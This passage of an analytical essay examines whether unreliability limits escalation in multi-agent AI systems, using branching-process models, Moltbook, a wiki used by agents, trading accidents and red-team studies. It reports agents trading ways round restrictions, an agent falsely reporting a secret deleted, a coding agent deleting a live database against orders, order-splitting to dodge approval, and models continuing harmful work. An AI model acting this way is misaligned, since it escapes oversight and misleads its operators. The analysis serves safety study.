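The average change across all configurations was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5 points, so the average is a poor guide to the change on any particular task.

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another goes through a company's filings and a third looks at its operations. Crafting in Minecraft doesn't divide this way, and a single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. In the centralised group, one agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything necessary. Their messages to each other also used tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) from a fixed budget, leaving fewer for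 reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also report that groups tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The threshold comes from a regression in which, other things equal, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit is zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of roughly 45%. A plausible reason for the threshold is that a good agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of exchanging messages stays the same.

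The exact threshold deserves little weight. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once. The rule also failed on office tasks, where the single agent scored well above 45% and the decentralised group still improved on it. But on software repairs and command-line jobs, the threshold was right for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

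If the tendency is real, better models will gain less from working in groups on tasks of fixed difficulty. The gain shrinks only because a single agent can do more by itself, so the smaller gain doesn't make these models less dangerous.

### The seventeen-fold figure

In this study, Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised groups only 4.4-fold. Some papers wrongly credit these figures to Cemri and colleagues. The figures also don't mean what most readers would assume, though people often quote them as if they settled the matter.

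*Error amplification* is how much more error a multi-agent system shows than a single agent on the same work. Kim and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first divides the group's task failure rate by the single agent's, which they report gives about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report give slightly lower ratios. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent agents on 37.0%, so the ratio is (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466), or 1.18. For the other architectures, it is between 0.98 and 1.03.

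The 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on records of runs, of how much extra computing work coordination failures cause. They can't be measures of how much more often groups got wrong results, because single agents failed on 53% of the tasks, so even a group that failed every time would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The study's introduction misleadingly describes the 17.2 as individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

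The figure is puzzling even as a measure of work. Independent agents exchanged no messages and took only 58% more turns than a single agent, yet they had the highest amplification. Trace-level amplification also had no significant effect on success after controlling for other features of coordination, so the figure can't support the claim that errors multiply until a group collapses. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is similarly weak evidence that central checking repairs a group.

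### Without a fixed budget or a single right answer

Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. Their fitted formula for n agents, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7 measured for a single agent. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens left for its own reasoning.

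But an escalation may gain computing power as it spreads. If every new agent has its own computing budget, as it would when agents start copies of themselves on other machines, the messages it exchanges take time but don't reduce how much the other agents can reason. The messages would still slow the group down, which might matter a great deal if people were responding quickly, but they need not make ten agents less capable than one.

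The benchmarks also require the group to deliver one correct result. Suppose three agents each have a 30% chance of finding a way into a network, and their errors are independent. If the group had to choose one plan by majority vote, at least two agents would have to be right, which happens only 22% of the time, less often than a single agent succeeds. If only one agent has to get in, the same three agents have a 66% chance of success (1 − 0.7³). Correlated errors reduce this advantage, and if all three agents always fail on the same networks, the chance falls back to 30%.

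Agents that coordinate badly may still be able to do what each could do alone. If they ignore each other, they are several single agents, each with its own chance of success. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the groups that did worse than one agent had to share a budget and combine their work, and an escalation may not require either.

Coordination failures matter most when no agent has everything it needs. One agent might have a password while another has found the machine it opens, and neither can get in until one tells the other. Anderson's point about chaining weaknesses that different agents have found is an example. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied were often bad at this step unless their instructions pointed them to the right agent, and an unplanned collective has nobody to write such instructions. This supports the ceiling version of the argument, but only for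 attacks that depend on combining what different agents know. Poor coordination doesn't protect against an attack that one agent can complete and the others can copy.

A group can also do worse than its members would alone if their messages mislead them or stop them from acting. An agent may give up on a route it would otherwise have tried because another agent wrongly reported that it was closed, and agents in a deadlock wait for help they may not need. Both failures depend on agents deferring to each other, so a single agent that ignores the message and tries anyway can undo them.

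## Whether failures stop activity that spreads from agent to agent

An instruction that most agents ignore can still spread through a collective if each agent that follows it reaches enough others. Suppose an agent that orders office supplies finds a way around its spending limit and describes the trick in a folder that five other agents read. Each has a 30% chance of using the trick and describing it to five more. On average, the first agent recruits 1.5 others, and each of those recruits 1.5 more. This average is the *reproduction number*, R. If each agent that passes on the instruction reaches k others, and a fraction q of those follow it and pass it on, then R = kq. Epidemiologists use the same model, a *branching process*, for the early stage of an outbreak.

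Failures lower q, because an agent that misreads the note, loses it or breaks its own tools doesn't spread the trick. But failures are certain to end the spread only if R is at most 1, which for k = 5 requires q to be at most 0.2. In the example, the trick spreads even though 70% of the agents that read the note do nothing with it. If fifty agents read the folder instead of five, R is still 1.5 when 97% of them do nothing.

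### The chance of dying out

Even with R above 1, an escalation can end early by chance, because the first few agents may recruit nobody. Let s be the probability that an escalation with one starting point dies out. This happens only if the escalation dies out from every agent that the first one recruits. If the number of recruits per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent, individually unlikely events, then s is the smallest solution of s = e^(R(s − 1)). For R = 1.5, s is about 0.42, so the probability that ten independent starting points all die out is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.0002.

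| q, if k = 5 | R | One start dies out | Ten starts all die out | Rounds needed to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8 | certain | certain | – |
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 69% | 2% | 38 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 42% | 0.02% | 17 |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 20% | 1 in 8 million | 10 |

Failures that leave R above 1 still give people more time to notice the activity spreading. If a round takes an hour, lowering q from 0.4 to 0.24 means a thousandfold increase takes about 38 hours instead of 10. This supports the claim that failures slow an escalation, but they stop it only if R falls to 1 or below.

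Even then, the escalation may not stop soon. One starting agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) active agents, including itself, which is 5 for R = 0.8 and 20 for R = 0.95. At R = 0.95 the standard deviation is about 87, because most escalations end almost at once but a few involve hundreds of agents.

The spread may also be very uneven, which makes it more likely to die out. Escalation that depends on a few well-connected agents is easily stopped until it reaches one of them. Suppose one active agent in ten recruits 15 others and the other nine recruit none. R is still 1.5, but activity that starts from one agent now dies out 94% of the time, and activity that starts from ten agents dies out completely 53% of the time.

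*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's first unprompted deviation as a mutation and its spread to other agents as contagion. If an agent goes wrong with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one deviation in M independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. An agent that goes wrong once in 100,000 decisions would produce about ten deviations in a million decisions, each a possible starting point for contagion. Ten starting points aren't many for a large collective. But the deviations may not be independent, and Wu and colleagues note that agents with the same prompt or model version may go wrong together.

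They also tested whether agents that rarely start something harmful will continue it once it is under way. They built 20 scenarios, including incident response, software release and medical communication, and ran each under three conditions. The model received either a legitimate task, a direct request to do harm, or a record of unfinished harmful work, with the next harmful action ready to carry out and the single instruction to continue. Across four model set-ups, the models did harm in 0–5% of the legitimate tasks and 40–95% of the continuations. The rate for continuations was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than the rate for direct requests.

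These results suggest that q can be large even when agents almost never misbehave unprompted. If q were 0.4, an active agent would need to reach only three others for R to exceed 1. But the models received the harmful record as their own earlier work, and they might be less influenced by one from another agent. Each set-up also ran each scenario only once per condition, and no model could pass the work on. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against estimating R directly from their results.

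### Estimating R from logs

An investigator with complete logs could find when each agent first acted on an instruction and which messages and files it had read by then. The investigator could then trace each agent to the one whose message it followed, and estimate R as the average number of agents traced to each active agent. If the logs don't record which agent read what, the growth rate gives a rougher estimate of R. For example, if the number of newly active agents doubles every two hours, and an agent takes one hour to pick up the instruction and pass it on, R is about √2, or 1.4.

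It can be hard to tell whether one agent influenced another. Agents with the same task may find the same shortcut separately, and counting them as recruits makes R too high. It can also be hard to tell what lowered R. In the fuller model that Wu and colleagues use, k depends on how long an agent stays active. An agent that corrects itself and an agent that people shut down both drop out early, and the model combines them in a single recovery rate. A low R therefore doesn't show that the agents' own failures, or even their self-correction, stopped the activity.

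The size of the pool distorts the estimate most. Suppose R starts at 1.5 in a pool of 1,000 agents. Once 500 have acted on the instruction, half of all messages go to agents that have already acted, so each active agent recruits only 0.75 new ones on average. The number of recruits per round peaks when about a third of the pool has acted. If the escalation takes off, it usually ends after about 580 agents have acted, because too few agents remain to sustain it, though each of them is as easy to recruit as before.

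Averaged over the whole log of that escalation, R is just below 1, because the 580 agents include one starter and 579 recruits. Any escalation from a single start gives this result once it has ended, whatever ended it. To show whether failures act as a brake, R therefore has to be estimated from the early rounds, when the numbers are small and luck affects them most. If agents can start copies of themselves on other machines, the pool of potential recruits has no fixed size, so the escalation won't necessarily run out of them.

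An average can also hide a group in which the activity is growing. Suppose half of the agents can post to a shared board and recruit 1.6 others each, while the other half can't and recruit 0.2. The average is 0.9, which suggests that the activity will die out. But if the agents that can post recruit only others that can post, it keeps growing among them. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025), a study of infectious disease, derives how the threshold changes when an individual's reproduction number depends on that of whoever infected it.

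### When one success is enough

When many agents independently attempt the same chain of steps, most can fail without preventing at least one from completing it. By the product rule, an agent with a per-step success rate of 0.9 completes a 50-step chain about 0.5% of the time. If 700 agents attempt the chain independently, the probability that at least one completes it is 1 − (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%.

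A payroll job fails if any of its steps fails, but a break-in can be attempted through many different chains of steps and needs only one of them to work. After one works, we can infer little from the low success rate about how fast the method will spread.

Sharing partial successes helps even more than adding agents. Working alone, agents with p = 0.9 need about 194 attempts on average before one completes all 50 steps. If agents post their progress after every tenth step, in enough detail for others to continue from there, each ten-step stretch succeeds 35% of the time and takes about 2.9 attempts on average, so the whole chain takes about 14 short attempts. Sharing largely removes the compounding of errors over 50 steps without making any agent more reliable.

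Warnings help in a similar way. If only one of 100 possible routes works and 100 agents each choose at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. If each agent instead records the route it tried and later agents avoid it, one of them is certain to find the working route, provided the records are correct. One false entry could make all later agents skip that route.

Having many agents helps less when their errors are correlated. The 0.5% success rate might mean that each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance on any network, so 700 attempts on one network would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. It might also mean that all of the agents succeed half the time on 1% of networks and never on the rest. In that case, 700 attempts on a randomly chosen network would have only about a 1% chance of at least one success.

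The same correlation can make spreading less likely but faster. Suppose a q of 0.3 means that every copy follows the note in 30% of situations and none does in the other 70%. With k = 5, R is then 5 or 0. If activity starts ten times in the same situation, all ten die out about 70% of the time, compared with 0.02% if the agents decided independently. In the other 30% of cases, the number of active agents grows fivefold each round, leaving people very little time to respond.

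### Copying errors

The best argument that failures slow the spread of activity is that agents garble what they pass on. An instruction can reach many agents and still become useless, because each one summarises it, leaves something out and adds its own misunderstanding.

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error a self-replicating molecule can tolerate. If the molecule has L building blocks and each is copied correctly with probability u, a copy is perfect with probability u^L. If the original makes σ times as many copies of itself as the damaged versions do, it persists only if σu^L is greater than 1. Beyond this *error threshold*, errors accumulate faster than selection removes them, and the information in the original is lost. Longer molecules therefore need more accurate copying to persist.

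For agents, R plays a role similar to that of σ. An instruction might have 20 details that all have to be right, such as addresses, commands and the order of the steps. If each detail has a 95% chance of surviving a handover, all 20 survive 36% of the time. If R is 1.5, an agent with an intact instruction then passes on 0.54 intact copies on average, so the working instruction dies out. It would survive only if R were above 2.8.

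This argument is better than pointing to the failure rate, because it explains how a collective can lose an ability while its members remain active. But past the threshold, a molecule's damaged descendants continue to multiply, and agents may likewise keep spreading a garbled instruction, which may lead to no harm or to a different kind of harm. Simple instructions are also more likely to survive copying. With five details instead of 20, the intact copies have an R of about 1.16 and keep spreading. An escalation that needs only a short command is therefore much harder to stop this way than one that needs a detailed plan.

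Experiments confirm that text changes as models pass it along. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had each model produce its own version of a text and pass it to the next, and tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. The texts tended to drift towards certain states, called *attractors*, and this effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. The drift also depended on the model and its instructions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate documents through several languages and back, and found that repeating this distorts the information.

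These experiments used older models and gave agents no way to test whether an instruction still worked or to copy it exactly. Both help an instruction survive. If an agent tries a password and it fails, the agent can look for a better copy. Agents can also pass on a file or a link to the original, which makes u almost 1 however long the instruction is.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), deliberately planted instructions degraded as simulated assistants remembered and rewrote them, but they reached 60–80% of GPT-5.6 Luna assistants in larger simulations that restored clean copies. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied planted ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading one another through messages. Agents also wrote the ideas into files, so the ideas could return after an agent's working memory had been cleared. The ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating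 ideas. The warning lowered q a great deal, but it came from people, so it is evidence for a defence people can build rather than for a brake in the agents' own mistakes.

### What models do when they talk to each other

If copying errors make activity drift, long conversations between models should show where it goes. For the Claude 4 system card, a report on the models' testing, Anthropic (2025) ran conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, telling them little more than that they were free to do what they wanted. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations were about cosmic unity, often in emoji or with blank messages to represent silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model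 to behave this way.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the pattern by comparing it to an AI image copied repeatedly, in which a slight bias grows with each copy. Two copies of one model share the same inclinations, so neither corrects the other. This would also explain why the conversations were so similar. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who had run many of them recalled that basically all went from consciousness to gratitude to something like bliss.

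Drift of this kind could act as a brake if it also pulled agents away from harmful work, and there is some evidence that it did. Anthropic ran automated tests that gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, while another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one interaction, the model began by listing the parts of a covert network and ended in the bliss state, writing short mystical verses. Nobody had told it to abandon the plan, so this was an internal stop. Such stops were rare, since the model entered the bliss state within 50 turns in only about 13% of these interactions.

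The bliss state also disappeared from later models. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic took several models and ran 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns between two copies of each. Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss 32% of the time, and none did from the 4.5 generation onwards. Instead, 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's shrank to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to finish.

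So the content of the loop changed from one generation to the next, but the looping remained. Anthropic observed that models sometimes invented a small task to pursue together, but these efforts faded within a few turns. This is evidence against the fear that idle models will spontaneously develop and pursue a shared project. It is weaker evidence about escalation, because the models had no outside objective, few means of acting on the world and no other agents to recruit.

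The set-up may have caused some of the looping, since the copies had to keep talking for 30 turns and had no way to stop. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase.

### A loop in a working business

Two agents with a real job and a profit target also fell into a loop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. The researchers gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Both agents ran on the same model. Some mornings, the researchers found that the two had been chatting all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent described 12 hours and 47 minutes of this as an achievement.

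The loop stopped the agents from doing useful work, but they kept running. They didn't recruit other agents or gain access, so there was no escalation for the failure to limit. They repeated the night-long chats, which used computing power, until the researchers gave Seymour Cash firmer instructions.

People guided much of the rest of the experiment. Staff delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law bans such contracts. The manager was also a weak check on Claudius, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

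### Moltbook

Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, was a much larger test. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) says some observers thought they might be seeing a "liftoff" moment for AI agents.

The activity did grow very quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 290,251 posts and more than 1.8 million comments up to 8 February, after removing posts repeated word for word over 1,000 times. The number of agents interacting in a day rose from 19 to more than 23,000. But only 38,830 accounts had posted anything, under 3% of the sign-ups that the site had claimed six days earlier, and 18,285 accounts wrote all the comments, an average of about 100 each. No account remained an influential hub for long.

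A new agent counts towards R only if another agent caused it to join. A person may have signed it up instead, so growth in the number of accounts doesn't show that R is above 1. The pattern of interaction gives a better indication. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that total interactions rose with the size of the network at about the same rate as on human sites. If comments had set off ever more comments, the total should have risen faster. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found little sign of conversation as people know it. It leaves open whether the agents were only imitating the surface of social media, "without sustained exchange", or interacting in a way that looks very different from human conversation.

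These findings fit the view that large groups of agents produce a lot of activity and little coordinated action. They can't show that the agents' failures were the reason, because nobody knows how much of the activity came from agents. A mock religion called Crustafarianism, for example, spread across Moltbook in the site's first days. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that public records can't separate what agents did by themselves from what people prompted them to do, and that the site may barely have checked whether an account belonged to an agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report whose title describes Moltbook as a network that "any human can control". Most of the measurements cover only the site's first two weeks or so, which is too short to tell whether the activity would have died out without new sign-ups.

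### Agents that found a place to talk

Agents have since used a public wiki called DSEWiki to trade answers to their tasks and ways to get round restrictions. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its editing history that identified about 18,000 posts by agents describing themselves as OpenAI systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board, which nobody had set up for that purpose.

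This exchange differs from the self-conversations in ways that affect whether unreliability can stop it. The agents on the wiki had tasks to complete, so an answer one posted could be useful to the next, which could read it without joining a conversation or keeping a discussion coherent for 30 turns. The wiki also stored each post exactly as written, so later readers didn't depend on a chain of summaries.

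We can't infer R from the number of posts, because it is unclear how the agents came to use the same wiki. One agent may have led others there through a channel investigators haven't identified. Wu and colleagues also consider it possible that the agents found the site separately, or that something in their tasks pointed them to it. If the agents arrived separately, cutting the links between them would not have kept them away, but it would have stopped them from using each other's answers.

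## When failures cause harm instead of stopping the system

A failing agent drops out of an escalation only if it stops affecting anything else. Many failing agents continue to have effects, as the payroll agent in the earlier example did when it set up the wrong salary.

### Halting and carrying on

Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network, have distinguished these cases since the early 1980s. When a *fail-stop* component fails, it halts before passing on a wrong result, and the other components can tell. A component with a *Byzantine* failure can do anything, including sending different false messages to different components. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease chose the name in 1982, after an imaginary army whose generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The failure needn't be deliberate. A broken thermometer that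 reports 20 degrees to one computer and 90 to another also has a Byzantine failure.

Byzantine failures, in which a component can send arbitrary messages, are much harder to guard against than crashes. If up to f components can crash, f + 1 copies are enough to keep one running. If up to f can have Byzantine failures and messages are unsigned, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members to be sure of reaching agreement. Tolerating one faulty component therefore takes two copies for a crash and four for a Byzantine failure. Even four copies won't help if their errors are correlated.

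A language model usually produces an answer whether or not it has a good one, and the software around it acts on that answer. An agent can therefore keep acting after it fails, but the stopping version of the brake argument treats agents as fail-stop, meaning that they halt when they fail. Some agents can't stop even after announcing that they will. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent named Ash that declared "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times during an argument, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. Ash had no way to mute incoming messages.

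### How failure can create more work

Suppose a lead agent asks a second agent to look up a customer. The second agent runs a search tool, which uses network software to contact a database. The two agents, the tool and the network software each make three attempts before giving up. If the database is down, the network software calls it three times for every request from the tool. The tool's three attempts make nine calls, the second agent's make 27, and the lead agent's bring the total to 3⁴ = 81 calls to a database that was already failing.

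Retries multiply like this only when most calls fail. If each call fails independently with probability f, the average number of calls per request is (1 − f⁸¹)/(1 − f), which is 2 when half of them fail, 10 when 90% fail and 56 when 99% fail. Retries therefore add few calls when faults are occasional, and they can keep a long chain of steps from failing. They become dangerous when overload causes the failures, because each retry then makes the next failure more likely. The overload can continue after someone has repaired the original fault.

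More generally, suppose each request fails with probability f, and each failure leads to m new requests, such as retries, alarms or messages asking for help. The reproduction number is then R = fm. Failures lowered R in the model of a spreading instruction, but here they raise it. With m = 3, if 20% of requests fail, the collective handles an average of 2.5 requests for every original one. If 40% fail, R is 1.2 and the activity grows until something limits it. Unreliability causes this growth, so making the agents reliable enough to bring R below 1 would end it.

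A limit of three attempts caps calls at 81, but alarms often have no such limit. A monitoring agent might open a new repair ticket every five minutes until a fault disappears, and each ticket would start another repair agent. After an hour, a dozen agents would be working on the same fault. If some of them restart the server and the restarts set off more alarms, the repairs prolong the problem.

Messages can multiply faster. If one of six agents writes to the whole group by mistake, and each of the other five replies to everyone that the message wasn't meant for it, those five replies can prompt 25 more, and then 125. Two agents can also correct each other endlessly. One converts the dates in a staff list to the British format, the other converts them back to the American one, and both are following their instructions correctly. Each correction triggers one more, so R is 1 and the activity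 neither grows nor dies out.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Simple programs have already caused large losses by carrying on after something went wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against a large stockbroker, documents one such case in detail. Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician copying new code to the router's eight servers missed one.

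The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once activated the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders intended for the new code therefore triggered the old function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders without counting how many had gone through. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the information never reached the router.

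In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have.

The fault did not slow the router, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring program raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. In an attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made matters worse because those servers then began to run the old function too. The orders continued until Knight stopped them, so the stop came from outside the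 system.

Knight's system had also sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), written by a web-operations engineer, argues that the regulator's order cannot serve as a post-mortem, because the regulator was establishing which required controls were missing, not explaining why the situation made sense to the people in it. That is a good reason not to blame the staff too readily, but it doesn't cast doubt on the timings or losses.

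### The Flash Crash, 2010

Knight's failure began with one broken program, but the Flash Crash was produced jointly by programs that mostly worked as intended. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written with the futures regulator, describes how major US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. US shares lost $862 billion in value over 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data quoted by ForexLive (2010). Most of that loss was temporary, so it isn't comparable to the cash Knight lost.

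The regulators traced the crash to a fund manager selling E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The manager's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them among themselves. At the height of this, they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The extra trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

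The high-frequency firms seem to have traded much as they had on the three previous days. Checking each program separately would therefore have revealed little, because the problem came from how the programs responded to one another.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, prices steadied and the recovery began, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. This stop was also external, but it was automatic, so nobody at the exchange had to work out in time what was happening.

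Meanwhile, many other trading programs were fail-stop and paused when prices moved sharply. This left some shares with so few buyers that a few of them briefly traded for a cent. Halting is safe only if nothing else depends on the component that halts. For example, an agent that stops partway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than one that finishes the job badly.

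Regulators responded by adding more external stops. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports new rules that halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. The regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but it warned that a pause that short might not be enough after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

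### Agents with real tools

Language-model agents fail in more varied ways than trading programs, and *Agents of Chaos* is a useful first-hand record. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents, running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to shared chat channels. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The study tested whether certain failures could happen, so it can't show how common they are.

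In one case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a fictional password and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, got the researcher's approval twice, and wiped its own mail setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The false report could have done further damage if anyone had relied on it.

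The researchers also tried four ways of trapping agents in loops. When one researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped. The researcher then asked it to monitor a file that would change with every check. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, said the setup was complete and moved on. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

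In the third test, an agent named Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself and posted its source code so the two could compare. After about six minutes, it resolved the confusion and ended the exchange. In the last test, Ash and Flux were told to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

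Two agents in these results stopped on their own, but neither case looks much like failure acting as a brake. Ash stopped because it correctly judged that its task was done, and Flux stopped because it corrected an error. A refusal in another test also depended on the agent getting something right. A researcher tried to make an agent broadcast a disguised message that would have told its readers to send out their identifiers and spread false information. The agent decoded the message, recognised the attack and refused, whereas a less capable agent might have passed it on.

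In the same study, unreliability also limited what the agents did by themselves. The agents could wake themselves every 30 minutes and schedule their own tasks, but these functions were faulty. The tasks frequently failed to run, and people often had to restart them. The fault was in the software, and its developers fixed part of the problem during the study. Even after the fix, the agents did not use these functions to pursue longer projects unless someone told them to, so a lack of initiative may have limited them as much as unreliability did.

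Outside the laboratory, an agent can destroy data that matters. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, after he told it to change nothing without permission. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate live databases from those used in development.

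### Failing through incompetence and failing through competence

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report on multi-agent systems, which deals mainly with unreliability rather than deception, gives reasons to doubt that harmful failures will disappear as agents improve. Ash's mail reset might suggest that such failures come from weak agents, but in one of the report's invented examples, competent agents cause most of the damage by acting efficiently on one incompetent agent's mistake. That agent misreads the format of a number. The others then order materials, reorganise a factory and book lorries to match, and the company has committed millions by the time managers notice.

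Reid and colleagues also give an example in which no agent misreads anything. An inventory agent must keep goods in stock, while a finance agent must limit the money tied up in them. The finance agent requires approval for orders over $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Reid and colleagues expect the risk from such conflicts to grow as agents get better at achieving their individual objectives.

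The third premise of the brake argument is that present agents are unreliable. Incompetence at a difficult step can end an escalation, but incompetence at the start can set one off if the later steps are easy. For instance, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted partly on a mistaken belief about how their test was scored.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first, *interactive complexity*, means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't quickly understand. The second, *tight coupling*, means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow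 from the system's design, not because they are frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

A collective whose agents can all message one another and act within seconds has both properties. Perrow's theory therefore suggests that unreliability can slow escalation only if agents are loosely coupled, because one agent's failure then has time to die out or be noticed. In a tightly coupled collective, other agents act on the failure before anyone can tell what it was.

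Perrow's critics at Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very few accidents. They attributed the low accident rate to backup arrangements, constant training and a culture that lets the people closest to a problem make decisions. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in a 1993 study of US nuclear weapons and found enough near misses to side largely with Perrow. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist, objected that Perrow's two properties are too vague to measure and that his theory explains few real accidents. He argued that even the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow's main example, had ordinary management causes such as neglected warnings.

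Hopkins's account fits Knight Capital fairly well, since a second technician checking the eighth server might have prevented the episode. The Flash Crash fits Perrow's account better, because fixing any one firm's program would not obviously have removed the danger.

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued in 2009 that both camps confuse reliability with safety. A component can reliably do something dangerous, like a trading program that always sells 9% of the volume, or fail often without hurting anyone, like a scheduler that doesn't run. The brake argument infers safety from unreliability, so if Leveson is right, it has to explain why failures would make the particular system in question safer.

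### Accidents without escalation

People who think unreliability acts as a brake can accept all of this and reply that accidents are different from escalation. Deleting one database, for example, doesn't cause others to be deleted. Harm from failures may be local, visible and quickly ended, so failures could prevent runaway growth even if they caused accidents every day.

The reply is logically sound, because how far activity spreads and how much harm it does are separate quantities. Suppose a collective has *a* starting points a year, each active agent does harm *h* on average, and R is below 1. The expected yearly harm is then ah/(1 − R). If greater unreliability lowers R from 0.5 to 0.2, each start leads to 1.25 active agents on average instead of 2. But if it also doubles the harm each agent does, the expected harm rises from 2ah to 2.5ah, even though activity spreads less.

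| Case | Duration | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database | One action | Live data deleted, later restored | Nothing further happened |
| Ash's mail reset | One action | Owner had to reinstall the mail setup | Nothing further happened |
| Flux answering itself | About 6 minutes | Source code posted in a shared channel | The agent corrected its error |
| Ash and Flux relay | At least 9 days | About 60,000 tokens used | The owner intervened |
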